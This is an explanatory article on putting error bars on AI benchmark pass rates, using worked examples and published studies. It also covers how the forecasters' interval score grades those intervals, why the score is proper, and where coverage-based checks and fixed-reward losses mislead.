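# Scoring the error bars on AI benchmark results with the interval score

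## What an error bar on a benchmark score claims

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks for testing an AI model. The usual result is the model's pass rate, or accuracy, which is the share of questions it gets right. Some evaluation reports include an error bar, a range that shows how far off the pass rate might be. Forecasters grade such ranges with the interval score, which penalizes a range for its width and, if the value it was meant to contain falls outside it, for the distance by which it missed. Applying the score to a benchmark result therefore requires knowing what value the error bar was meant to contain, which evaluators often don't specify.

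If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the evaluator can report "80%, standard error 4 points" or a 95% interval of about 72% to 88%.

### Where the 4 points come from

Each question scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model passes a randomly drawn question with probability p, a single score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n because the variances of independent scores add. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed pass rate and p. Since p is unknown, the evaluator substitutes the observed 0.80, which gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The average of many independent scores follows a roughly bell-shaped curve, by the central limit theorem, and about 95% of the area under such a curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of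 its centre. The 95% interval is therefore 80 ± 1.96 × 4 points, or 72.2 to 87.8.

This binomial formula assumes that the questions are drawn independently from one pool. They can differ in difficulty, because the model still passes a randomly drawn question with probability p. The formula also needs enough right and wrong answers for the bell curve to fit. For a model that gets 100 out of 100, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100 to 100. The Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927, gives about 96 to 100 in that case and 71 to 87 for the model with 80 right answers. Chandrahas (2026) includes both the Wilson interval and the exact Clopper-Pearson interval in *evalci*, a software library for evaluators, and warns that both still assume independent questions.

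### Three targets, three widths

The 4 points describe the gap between the observed 80% and the model's expected pass rate on all questions of the kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the benchmark's questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of such questions. By contrast, a developer checking whether an update broke something may care only about the model's average score on these exact 100 questions over many runs. A colleague who plans to repeat the test wants to know what score the next run will show.

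The widths differ because the score has two sources of noise. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may pass a question on one try and fail it on the next. And a different draw of questions would have been a little easier or harder. Miller writes the variance of the score as the sum of the variances from these two sources, divided by the number of questions.

Suppose the model always passes 70% of the questions in the pool, always fails 10%, and passes the other 20% half of the time. Its expected pass rate is 80%, and the variance of its score on one randomly chosen question is 0.16, as in the binomial formula. The randomness of the answers contributes 0.05 of that variance (0.2 × 0.25), and the choice of questions contributes 0.11. Suppose also that the 100 benchmark questions have the same mix. If we only want to estimate the expected pass rate on these questions,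 only the 0.05 matters, and the standard error falls to √(0.05/100), or 2.2 points. The difference between two runs includes the error of both, so if the runs are the same size, its variance is twice that of a single run.

| What the interval should contain | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | How often the usual 72–88 interval would contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pass rate on these 100 questions | 2.2 | 75.6 to 84.4 | over 99.9% |
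| Expected pass rate on all questions of the kind | 4.0 | 72.2 to 87.8 | 95% |
| Score of a second run on the same 100 questions | 3.2 | 73.8 to 86.2 | 99% |
| Score of a run on 100 fresh questions | 5.7 | 68.9 to 91.1 | 83% |

The usual interval is therefore nearly twice as wide as it needs to be for the fixed set of questions, and clearly too narrow for a score on fresh ones. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a similar result with real models. NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (on the questions in the benchmark) from "generalized accuracy" (on the wider universe of similar questions). On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, intervals from the simple average were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark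 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

With one answer per question, an evaluator cannot tell how much of the 0.16 comes from the model's inconsistency, because the model could get 80 answers right whether it is inconsistent on many questions or on none. Repeating the questions shows how much comes from inconsistency and also reduces that part. With four answers to each of the 100 questions, the standard error in the example drops from 2.2 to 1.1 points for the fixed set, but only from 4.0 to 3.5 for the whole pool. No number of repeats would bring the standard error for the whole pool below 3.3. Variation between runs also mattered less than the small sample of questions in *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark of detective cases with only 37 questions. The best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the 95% confidence lower bound was the 86th percentile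 after allowing for the questions, the runs and a sample of only five people.

It is unclear how literally to take the super-population, since few benchmarks are random samples. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, and only 17.1% used random sampling, even in part. In the rest, authors chose questions by topic or by rule, or used what was at hand. The formula still gives 4 points for such a benchmark, but that figure estimates how far the score may be from the average over a pool of questions that nobody has defined.

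An interval for either of the two expected pass rates is a confidence interval, which comes from a procedure that captures a fixed, unknown value in a stated share of repetitions. An interval for a later score is a prediction interval, and its target is a value that someone will observe. The two can differ greatly in width. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fits a line through the results of 34 models to predict a model's GPQA score from its score on a coding benchmark. The slope of the line is 0.513, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.08, but the 95% prediction interval for a single model's GPQA score is ±16.2 points. Adding more models would make the estimate of the line more precise, but individual models would still scatter around it.

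A later run may also differ in ways that no sampling formula includes. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which had reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU because testers used different evaluation software. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the binomial standard error is roughly 0.4 points, and a prediction interval built from it around either score would have missed the other by more than 13 points. Scores from different testers can also agree much more closely. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, measured 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points.

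It is hard to know in advance which case applies. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5% of the public results they collected lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences will be sampling noise, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for.

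### Coverage, sharpness and two meanings of "honest"

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the value they are meant to capture. The nominal level is the coverage the evaluator states, written 1 − α, so α = 0.05 for a 95% interval. Coverage alone is easy to achieve. An interval from 0 to 100 always contains the pass rate, but it is useless. Intervals are therefore also judged on sharpness, which is how narrow they are, regardless of whether they contain the right value.

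Coverage is a property of the procedure that produces the interval. Once the evaluator has reported "72 to 88", the model's expected pass rate either lies in that range or does not, and a single report cannot show whether the procedure works 95% of the time. Many readers take the interval to mean that the pass rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Strictly, that describes a credible interval, which comes from a Bayesian calculation with a starting belief. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, considers the distinction largely irrelevant to practical decisions, and the two kinds of interval do typically converge for large data sets. With 100 questions and a strong starting belief, they can differ, which makes it ambiguous to call an interval "honest".

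An evaluator might already have tested close relatives of the new model on 300 similar questions, of which they passed 75%, and regard those answers as just as informative as the new model's own. Adding the new model's 80 out of 100, she gets 305 out of 400 and believes, with 95% probability, that its pass rate lies between about 72% and 80%. If she prints this range, she is honest in the forecaster's sense, which requires the interval to run from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of her own distribution of belief.

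A statistician may call an interval honest in another sense, if its coverage reaches the nominal level whatever the true value is. Her method fails badly by that standard. If the new model's true pass rate is 88%, her interval will never contain it, since even 100 right answers out of 100 would only raise its upper end to 85%. The formula's interval of 72 to 88 would have better coverage, but printing it would misstate her belief. Neither choice is deceitful about the data, and a rule that rewards people for reporting what they believe need not reward nominal coverage. The interval score comes from forecasting, which is concerned with stated beliefs, while most error bars on benchmarks are confidence intervals or parts of one.

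### Questions that come in groups

So far we have treated every question as a separate draw from the pool, which statisticians call independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. But many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, called clusters. A reading test may have ten questions about one passage, and a coding test may include many tasks from one software repository. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, includes each problem in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a reading passage is likely to fail several of the questions about it, so the evaluator learns less from the tenth question than from the first.

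The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike results are within a cluster. It is 0 when the results are uncorrelated and 1 when the model either passes or fails every question in the cluster. For a cluster of m questions, each with variance σ², the variance of the total is mσ² plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. This is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent questions, mσ², and that factor is called the design effect. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

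Suppose the 100 questions in the example come from ten passages, with ten questions each, and ρ is 0.74. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, and its square root is 2.77. The standard error rises from 4 points to 11, as if the model had answered only 13 independent questions. The interval would run from 58 to 102. The upper end is impossible, which suggests that ten clusters are too few for the bell curve to be a good approximation.

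An evaluator with the question-by-question results does not need to know ρ. For each pair of questions in the same cluster, Miller multiplies their deviations from the average score. He then sums these products, divides by n², and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If deviations within clusters tend to share a sign, the sum is positive and the error bar widens. On real benchmarks, he found standard errors up to about three times the ordinary ones.

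This correction is needed when the target is the expected pass rate on all questions of the kind, because another draw would bring other passages. If the target is the expected pass rate on these exact questions, the passages are fixed and the only noise is in the model's answers. Those are independent from one question to the next if the evaluator asks each question separately, so no correction is needed. Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. In the earlier example with four answers to each of 100 questions, treating them as 400 independent results would give a standard error of 2.0 points for the whole pool, when the correct figure is 3.5.

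### What evaluators report

Discussions of current practice most often cite a figure of 16%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), for instance, states that only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. The number comes from a review by Bean and colleagues, who found that 16.0% of their 445 papers "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". People who cite the figure tend to omit two details. A paper could qualify with a significance test and no error bar, so the share with error bars may be lower. The papers also appeared between 2018 and 2024 at six machine-learning and language-processing conferences, so the figure does not describe 2025 or 2026. The coding was also somewhat rough. Where two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement across all the questions was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.52,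 where 1 is perfect agreement.

The evidence since then is patchier. Batzner and colleagues built a database that held more than 200,000 results from papers, leaderboards and test logs in May 2026. The field for the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate was filled in for 30% of rows on average across 31 formats. This average gives a small leaderboard the same weight as the largest source, which supplies 71% of the results, so the share of all results with an error bar could be much lower. For example, the field for the platform on which the model ran was filled in for 27% of rows on average across formats, but it was empty in 98% of all rows.

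Smaller surveys in neighbouring areas also found that results are usually reported without any uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) covers tests of AI hiring tools and found that 21 of 28 reports of results gave only point estimates. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that over half of the medical imaging papers from a major 2023 conference gave no uncertainty. Among the papers that did, only 12% of those on classifying images and 1% of those on outlining structures in images used confidence intervals.

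Arawjo went through recent charts in 2026 and observed that when AI developers do draw error bars, the bars mostly show one standard error in each direction. Google DeepMind gave accuracy plus or minus a standard error for a mathematics system. Scale AI printed a "±" without explaining it. Anthropic described its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which doesn't specify the confidence level and, read literally, suggests that the bars treat the questions as fixed. The only report Arawjo found with labelled 95% intervals was from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that the Gemini 2.5 Pro report also had labelled confidence intervals, for a virology test. Arawjo reported examples he came across and did not count the charts he looked at, so we can't tell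 from them how often the bar is a standard error.

In the worked example, a bar of one standard error either side of the score runs from 76 to 84. It contains the expected pass rate on all questions of the kind about 68% of the time, and the score on 100 fresh questions about 52% of the time. A reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval expects it to miss the expected pass rate one time in twenty, when it misses about one time in three. Arawjo therefore wants developers to draw 95% intervals. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under the score, as other sciences do, and leaves readers to multiply by 1.96 to get the half-width of a 95% interval. The two proposals conflict little, because Arawjo objects to standard errors as bars in a chart but accepts them in print. For a large benchmark, readers can calculate either number from the other, as long as it's labelled.

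Published guidance mostly accepts either standard errors or confidence intervals. The NeurIPS author checklist, as reprinted in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026), permits bars of one standard error if the paper states that this is what they show. A draft NIST guideline recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological risks, also accepts either, but it requires a confidence interval to include its level, and full credit requires the number of runs as well. An unlabeled bar can't be scored, because the interval score sets its penalty for a miss by α, which is one minus the interval's level.

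## The interval score and why it is proper for forecasts

For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, the interval score against an outcome y is

S(l, u; y) = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0).

The first term is the interval's width, the second is the penalty if the outcome falls below the interval, and the third is the penalty if it falls above. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40, so missing by one point adds as much to the score as 40 points of width. The multiplier is 20 for a 90% interval and 4 for a 50% interval, which should miss half the time.

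### Three error bars and one outcome

The model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly might then score 70% on 100 fresh questions. Before the second run, the evaluator could have drawn a bar of one standard error either side (76 to 84), the usual 95% confidence interval (72 to 88) or the 95% prediction interval for a fresh run (69 to 91). If readers take each bar for a 95% interval, the interval scores are as follows.

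| Interval | Width | Distance of the miss | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 to 84 | 8 | 6 | 240 | 248 |
| 72 to 88 | 16 | 2 | 80 | 96 |
| 69 to 91 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

The scores are in percentage points, like the outcome. *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025), a guide to a software package for forecasters, splits the score into dispersion (the interval's width), overprediction and underprediction. Both penalties in the table are for overprediction, because the intervals were too high. An evaluator who repeatedly saw overprediction on fresh questions might suspect that the model had been trained on the original ones.

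A single outcome is weak evidence, though. If the second run had given 78%, all three intervals would have contained it. The scores would have been 8, 16 and 22, and the one-standard-error bar would have scored best. The argument for the rule therefore uses the expected score, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

### Why the best report is a pair of quantiles

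The τ quantile of a distribution is the value that the outcome falls below with probability τ. Forecasters grade a quantile forecast x with the quantile loss, or pinball loss, which is 1 − τ for each point by which the outcome is below x and τ for each point by which it is above. The lower end of a 95% interval is a forecast of the 2.5% quantile, so its loss is 0.975 per point when the outcome is below it and 0.025 per point when the outcome is above. The upper end is a forecast of the 97.5% quantile, so the two rates are reversed.

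If the outcome lies inside the interval, the loss at each end is 0.025 per point of distance from the outcome. The two distances add up to the width w, so the total loss is 0.025w. If the outcome lies d points below the interval, the loss is 0.975d at the lower end and 0.025(w + d) at the upper end, for a total of 0.025w + d. Multiplying these totals by 40 gives the interval scores, w and w + 40d. For other levels, the multiplier is 2/α (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025, *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts using decompositions of the interval score*).

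To find the interval with the lowest expected score, let F(x) be the probability that the outcome is at most x, and raise the lower end l by a tiny amount ε. The interval becomes narrower, which saves ε. But if the outcome is below l, which has probability F(l), the miss grows by ε and costs another (2/α)ε. The expected change is

ε × [(2/α)F(l) − 1].

This is negative when F(l) is less than α/2 and positive when it is greater. Since F(l) never decreases as l rises, the expected score falls until l reaches the α/2 quantile and rises afterwards. Raising the upper end u by ε adds ε to the width and reduces the penalty by (2/α)ε with probability 1 − F(u), so the best u is the point that the outcome exceeds with probability α/2. Neither calculation involves the other end, so the best report is the equal-tailed interval, from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile. The proof works for any distribution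 with a finite mean, not just a bell curve, and a pass rate always has a finite mean because it lies between 0 and 100.

With a 95% interval, moving one end outwards by a point always adds 1 to the penalty, and removes 40 if the outcome lies further out. The move therefore lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of such an outcome is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score by reporting something other than what she believes. The interval score is proper for equal-tailed intervals. F can be the forecaster's belief, however mistaken. An overconfident forecaster expects her narrow intervals to score best, and she can learn otherwise only from the outcomes. F can also be the true distribution, in which case the proof shows that no interval has a lower expected score than the one between the true quantiles. Both readings assume that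 someone eventually observes the outcome, but no one can observe the expected pass rate on all questions of a kind.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the interval score back at least to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972), and many forecasters call it the Winkler score. They write it as a reward, with the sign reversed, and derive it from a more general theorem about quantiles. They also mention that the meteorologists Hamill and Wilks used an equivalent score for 50% intervals in 1995 and remarked that a strategy for gaming it "was not obvious". The proof shows that no such strategy exists, at least for a forecaster who cares only about her expected score.

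A scoring rule can look sensible and still reward forecasts that greatly understate their uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with forecasts from five runs of a weather model. The typical error was 1.55 times the spread of the five runs, so the forecasts needed widening. They multiplied the spread by a range of factors and checked which factor gave the best average score under each rule. For four proper rules for full distributions, the best factors were between 1.62 and 2.41. For an improper rule that rewarded the probability placed within one millibar of the outcome, the best factor was 0.02, which removes nearly all the stated uncertainty.

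### What the wrong width costs

Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the forecaster centres a 95% interval correctly but gives it a half-width of kσ. The width is 2kσ. Write φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative probability. The expected distance by which the outcome exceeds the upper end, counting zero when it doesn't, is σ times the integral of (z − k)φ(z) from k to infinity. The part with zφ(z) integrates to φ(k), and the part with kφ(z) to k(1 − Φ(k)). Both sides together, at 40 per point, give

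expected score = σ[2k + 80(φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k)))].

| Half-width | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98σ (half the right width) | 67% | 1.96σ | 6.92σ | 8.88σ |
| 1σ (one standard error read as 95%) | 68% | 2.00σ | 6.67σ | 8.67σ |
| 1.39σ (right width divided by √2) | 83% | 2.77σ | 3.03σ | 5.80σ |
| 1.64σ (a 90% interval read as 95%) | 90% | 3.29σ | 1.67σ | 4.96σ |
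| 1.96σ (right width) | 95% | 3.92σ | 0.76σ | 4.68σ |
| 2.94σ (1.5 times the right width) | 99.7% | 5.88σ | 0.04σ | 5.92σ |
| 3.92σ (double the right width) | over 99.9% | 7.84σ | under 0.01σ | 7.84σ |

Even the best interval has an expected score well above zero, because the outcome is uncertain. The expected score changes little near its minimum, so an interval 10% too wide or too narrow scores only about 2% worse on average. The score is good at exposing large errors in width. For example, treating error bars of one standard error as a 95% interval nearly doubles the expected score.

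The row for 1.39σ corresponds to the usual confidence interval when the outcome is a score on the same number of new questions. In the running example, σ is then 5.7 points. The expected interval score is about 33 points for the usual interval, 26 for the prediction interval, and 72 for the bar of one standard error, which extends only 0.71σ on each side.

Making an interval too narrow raises the expected score more than making it too wide by the same distance. Halving the right width moves each end inwards by 0.98σ and adds 4.2σ to the expected score, while moving each end outwards by 0.98σ adds only 1.2σ. Even doubling the width, which moves each end twice as far as halving does, adds only 3.2σ. The slope of the formula, 2 − 80(1 − Φ(k)), explains the difference. It never exceeds 2 on the wide side, where the only penalty for widening the interval is the added width, but it falls to −38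 on the narrow side as the width approaches zero.

Such asymmetry is common among proper rules. Buchweitz and Romano (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that many rules for full distributions, including the logarithmic score, can penalize an underestimate of a parameter more than an overestimate, or the reverse. They also show that forecasters can hedge when the distribution shifts between the forecast and the outcome.

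Without such a shift, the asymmetry is no reason to widen an honest interval. If a forecaster is unsure whether σ is 4 or 6 points, her distribution for the outcome has heavier tails than a normal distribution with σ = 5. Its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles already account for her doubt about σ, and the proof still applies to them, so widening the interval further would worsen her expected score.

### When the rule is unique

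The interval score is one of many proper rules for equal-tailed intervals. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) describes a family of rules that transform the scale with any increasing functions and then add two quantile losses with any positive weights. Under some technical conditions, this family includes essentially every strictly proper rule for these intervals, meaning every rule under which no other report has as good an expected score as the true interval.

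They then ask which rules meet some natural requirements. One is that adding five points to both the interval and the outcome leaves the score unchanged. An alternative is that the rule is differentiable and switching from percentages to proportions divides every score by 100. Under either requirement, the stretching functions must be straight lines. If we also require symmetry, so that scoring pass rates or failure rates gives the same result, the two weights must be equal. The only rule left is the interval score, up to a positive constant factor and an added term that depends only on the outcome. Neither change can alter a ranking of forecasters on the same outcomes.

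These properties suit some benchmarks better than others. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes it, but the interval score counts both as one point. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, a forum post that explains the rule for 90% intervals, recommends measuring width and distance on a logarithmic scale so that the lower end still matters. That version is also proper, because taking logarithms doesn't change which outcomes lie below a given end. It would put failure rates of 1% and 2% as far apart as 10% and 20%, but it is undefined for a model with no failures, because zero has no logarithm. The "confidence interval" in the post's title means a forecaster's range of belief.

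### Intervals that no rule can elicit

A scoring rule elicits a type of interval if reports of that type, and no others, get the best expected score. The interval score elicits equal-tailed intervals. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, across broad classes of distributions, no rule can elicit the shortest interval with 95% coverage, and none can elicit intervals whose only requirement is 95% coverage.

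The proofs rely on the fact that if a forecaster thinks two scenarios equally likely, an interval's expected score is halfway between its expected scores in the two. Suppose a rule did elicit every interval with exactly 95% probability, meaning that these intervals and no others get the best expected score. Let the interval from 70 to 90 have 95% probability in both scenarios, and let the interval from 74 to 94 have 97% in one and 93% in the other. Then 70 to 90 has the better expected score in each scenario, and therefore also for the forecaster who thinks them equally likely. But for her, 74 to 94 has a probability of 95% as well, so the two intervals should tie, which is a contradiction, so no such rule exists.

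Suppose the outcome has a 95% chance of lying between 50 and 60, spread evenly, and a 5% chance of lying between 70 and 100. The shortest 95% interval is then 50 to 60. In an alternative scenario, the 95% is spread evenly from 50 to 70, so the shortest interval is 50 to 70. If the forecaster gives the alternative any weight, even one in a million, 50 to 60 contains less than 95% and the shortest interval jumps to 50 to 70. Expected scores, however, change gradually with the weight. If 50 to 60 has the better expected score at zero weight, it still has the better score at very small weights, where a rule that rewards the shortest interval should already favour 50 to 70.

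This argument uses distributions with flat stretches and sudden steps. Brehmer and Gneiting have a more general version, but it too requires distributions with gaps. They leave open whether a rule exists for the shortest interval when every distribution is, say, a mixture of bell curves. If the forecaster's distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the shortest interval and the equal-tailed interval are the same, so the problem disappears. The distribution is roughly symmetric for a pass rate near 50% on a large benchmark, but less so near 0% or 100%.

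*On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what can go wrong with a skewed distribution. The outcome lies between 0 and 1 and follows a Beta(1, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 0.09 and is densest at zero. It could represent the pass rate on a very hard benchmark. One forecaster reports the shortest 75% interval, which starts at zero and is 0.13 wide. Another aims for the equal-tailed 75% interval but places both ends too high, giving an interval that is 0.19 wide and has 70% coverage. The second interval has the better expected score, 0.26 against 0.29, even though it is wider and covers less.

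The interval score works as designed here, since the first forecaster answered a different question. A 95% interval can leave 2.5% on each side, 1% below and 4% above, or any other split that adds up to 5%, and each split has its own proper rule. With penalties of 100 per point below the interval and 25 per point above, the best report would leave 1% below and 4% above. Askanazi and colleagues conclude that if a researcher knows the nominal level of two sets of intervals but not the split, the problem of ranking them is "perhaps unsolvable". They would rather have forecasters report full distributions, which do have proper rules.

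Brehmer and Gneiting agree that full distributions are the gold standard, but they draw a milder conclusion about intervals and ask for equal-tailed ones. This seems more practical for benchmark reports, since an evaluator can state in a few words how the miss probability is split between the two tails. If the report doesn't state the split, an interval for a very high or very low pass rate may score poorly only because it follows a different convention.

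### Why coverage and then width can mislead

A common alternative to a scoring rule is to check that the intervals have the right coverage on average and then prefer the narrowest. Gneiting and Raftery tested this in a simulation with three forecasting methods and 100,000 intervals from each. The series they used is a bilinear process, in which each value depends on the one before:

X(t+1) = ½X(t) + ½X(t)ε(t) + ε(t),

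where each ε(t) is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Given the current value X(t), the next one is normal with mean ½X(t) and standard deviation |1 + ½X(t)|. Some steps are therefore much harder to predict than others, and the forecaster knows in advance which.

| Method for the 95% interval | Coverage | Average width | Average score as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles, given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
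| Same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width for 95% average coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The printed scores are about twice what the formula gives. The expected score for the true quantiles should be 4.68/3.92 times the average width, or about 4.8. A common factor of two doesn't change the ranking. The minimum-width method ranks first by coverage and then width, but second by the interval score, behind the wider intervals from the true quantiles.

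The minimum-width method covers more outcomes when σ is small, because extra coverage there adds little width. Its half-width is σ√(2 ln(7.36/σ)). At a calm step with σ = 0.1, the interval extends 2.9σ either way and contains the next value 99.7% of the time. At σ = 4, it extends only 1.1σ and contains the next value 73% of the time. Once σ reaches 7.36, the interval shrinks to a single point, even though the outcome is least predictable at these steps. The higher coverage at calm steps offsets the lower coverage elsewhere, so the average is 95%.

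A rule that adds the interval's width to a fixed penalty for each miss, whatever the distance, would give the same intervals. With a penalty of C, the expected score is 2kσ + 2C(1 − Φ(k)), which is lowest where φ(k) = σ/C. A penalty of 18.4 gives exactly the minimum-width method. Askanazi and colleagues discuss this collapse to a point as Casella's paradox. To avoid it, whoever sets the penalty would need to know σ. A penalty of 68 points makes a 95% interval optimal when σ is 4 points, but when σ is 8 the best interval under the same penalty covers only 88%. The interval score needs no such adjustment, because the typical distance of a miss grows with σ.

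The dispute behind the simulation was over what makes a prediction interval relevant. Kabaila (1999), in *The Relevance Property For Prediction Intervals*, wanted an interval to relate to what actually happened while the data were collected, rather than to what might have happened. Gneiting and Raftery consider propriety a simpler and more general criterion that leads to the same preferred interval.

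Average coverage can also hide errors when a forecaster isn't trying to exploit it. Suppose an evaluator puts the same error bar on two benchmarks, one with σ = 2 points and one with σ = 8. An interval with a half-width of 13.2 points contains practically every outcome on the first and 90% on the second, so its average coverage is 95%. Its average expected score is 33.0 points, while intervals with the right width for each benchmark would average 23.4. Allen and colleagues make the same criticism of many conformal methods, which guarantee average coverage by construction but often produce intervals of a fixed length.

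They therefore distinguish unconditional calibration, which is about the average over all forecasts, from a stricter property they call auto-calibration. An interval forecast has it if, among all the occasions on which the forecaster reports a particular interval, the outcome falls below it in a share α/2 of cases and above it in another α/2. They split the expected interval score into three parts:

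expected score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the expected score of someone who always reports the overall quantiles of the outcome. Discrimination is how much the forecasts would improve on that score if any errors in their endpoints were corrected. Miscalibration is how much those errors worsen the expected score, and it is zero only for auto-calibrated forecasts.

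For the bilinear process, the constant interval uses the overall quantiles, so its score, 16.09 in the printed units, is the uncertainty. It has no miscalibration, and it has no discrimination because it carries no information about the current value. The true conditional quantiles also have no miscalibration, but their discrimination is 16.09 − 9.55 = 6.54. The minimum-width intervals have the same discrimination, since the current value can be recovered from their midpoints, but their miscalibration is 10.64 − 9.55 = 1.09. Average coverage is close to 95% for all three, so it cannot distinguish them.

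In real data, nobody knows the true quantiles given each interval, so Allen and colleagues estimate them with isotonic regression. This method assumes that the true quantiles never fall as the forecaster reports higher ends, which makes the test slightly weaker than one for full auto-calibration.

Coverage checks have a further weakness with small benchmarks, because the number of right answers is a whole number. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example that fits a test with three tasks. The chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, and the forecaster must report an 80% interval. The intervals 1–2, 0–2, 1–3 and 0–3 are all valid equal-tailed intervals with an expected score of 3, but their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. A check for 80% coverage would eventually reject a forecaster who always reported 0–3, although no other interval has a better expected score. Comparing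 average interval scores remains valid in such cases, but it gives forecasters no reason to choose the narrowest of the four.

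## Can the score judge a confidence interval for a fixed pass rate?

The proof of propriety assumes a fixed interval and a varying outcome, but a confidence interval varies with the sample of questions, while the model's expected pass rate on all questions of that kind is one fixed number. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true pass rate and can use it as the outcome y in the formula. But if the true rate is 80%, the best report is "80 to 80", which has no width and no penalty and so scores zero. Every quantile of a fixed number is the number itself, so under a proper score an evaluator does best by reporting that number. Propriety implies nothing about how often her intervals would contain the true rate over repeated samples.

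No evaluator knows the true pass rate, so we can only judge her procedure by its expected score over the samples she might have drawn, and that score depends on the true pass rate. Someone who reports the interval "80 to 80" for every model, without testing any, scores 0 if the model's pass rate is 80% and 400 if it is 70%. No procedure that uses data can match the score of 0 at 80%, so no sensible procedure is best at every pass rate.

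Even when the true pass rate is fixed, whether the interval will contain it is random. *Confidence as Forecast* (Lee, 2026) treats the confidence level as a probability forecast of that event and shows that 1 − α is the best constant forecast under any strictly proper scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 or 0), lower is better. Always forecasting 95% for a 95% interval scores 0.0475 on average, while always forecasting 100% scores 0.05. This method scores only the stated confidence level and ignores the interval's endpoints, so an evaluator who reports "0 to 100" and forecasts 100% gets a perfect score.

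### A fixed reward for coverage

A more obvious way to grade the ends is to charge for width and give a fixed reward if the interval contains the truth. Casella and Hwang (1991), in *Evaluating Confidence Sets Using Loss Functions*, studied losses of this kind, which for an interval have the form

loss = c × width − (1 if the interval contains the true value, otherwise 0).

Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, examined the usual interval for a normal mean when the standard deviation is unknown. The evaluator estimates the standard error from the spread of her data, so the interval is wide in some samples and narrow in others. If c is 0.05 per point, containing the truth is worth 20 points of width. In a sample where the interval is 30 points wide, the loss is 0.5 if the interval contains the truth and 1.5 if it doesn't. If the evaluator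 shrinks the interval to a single point at the sample mean, the loss is 0, because a point has no width and practically never hits the truth exactly. Shrinking every interval wider than 20 points to a point therefore lowers the loss each time, whatever the true mean and standard deviation are. Under this loss, the evaluator does best to report no error bar when her data look most uncertain.

Casella and colleagues concluded that "there is a problem with the loss function". They proposed replacing the width with an increasing function of it that never exceeds 1, so that the penalty for width can't exceed the reward for coverage. For pass rates, a small enough c has the same effect, since no interval is wider than 100 points. But the best coverage would still depend on the standard error, as it did under the fixed penalty for each miss in the previous section.

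Gneiting and Raftery proposed the interval score to solve this problem. They argue that a meaningful comparison needs intervals with either equal coverage or equal width, and they apply the score to intervals with the same nominal level. The score removes the incentive to shrink an interval to a point. With a known standard error σ, a point at the sample mean has an expected score of about 32σ, compared with 4.68σ for the 95% interval (lower is better).

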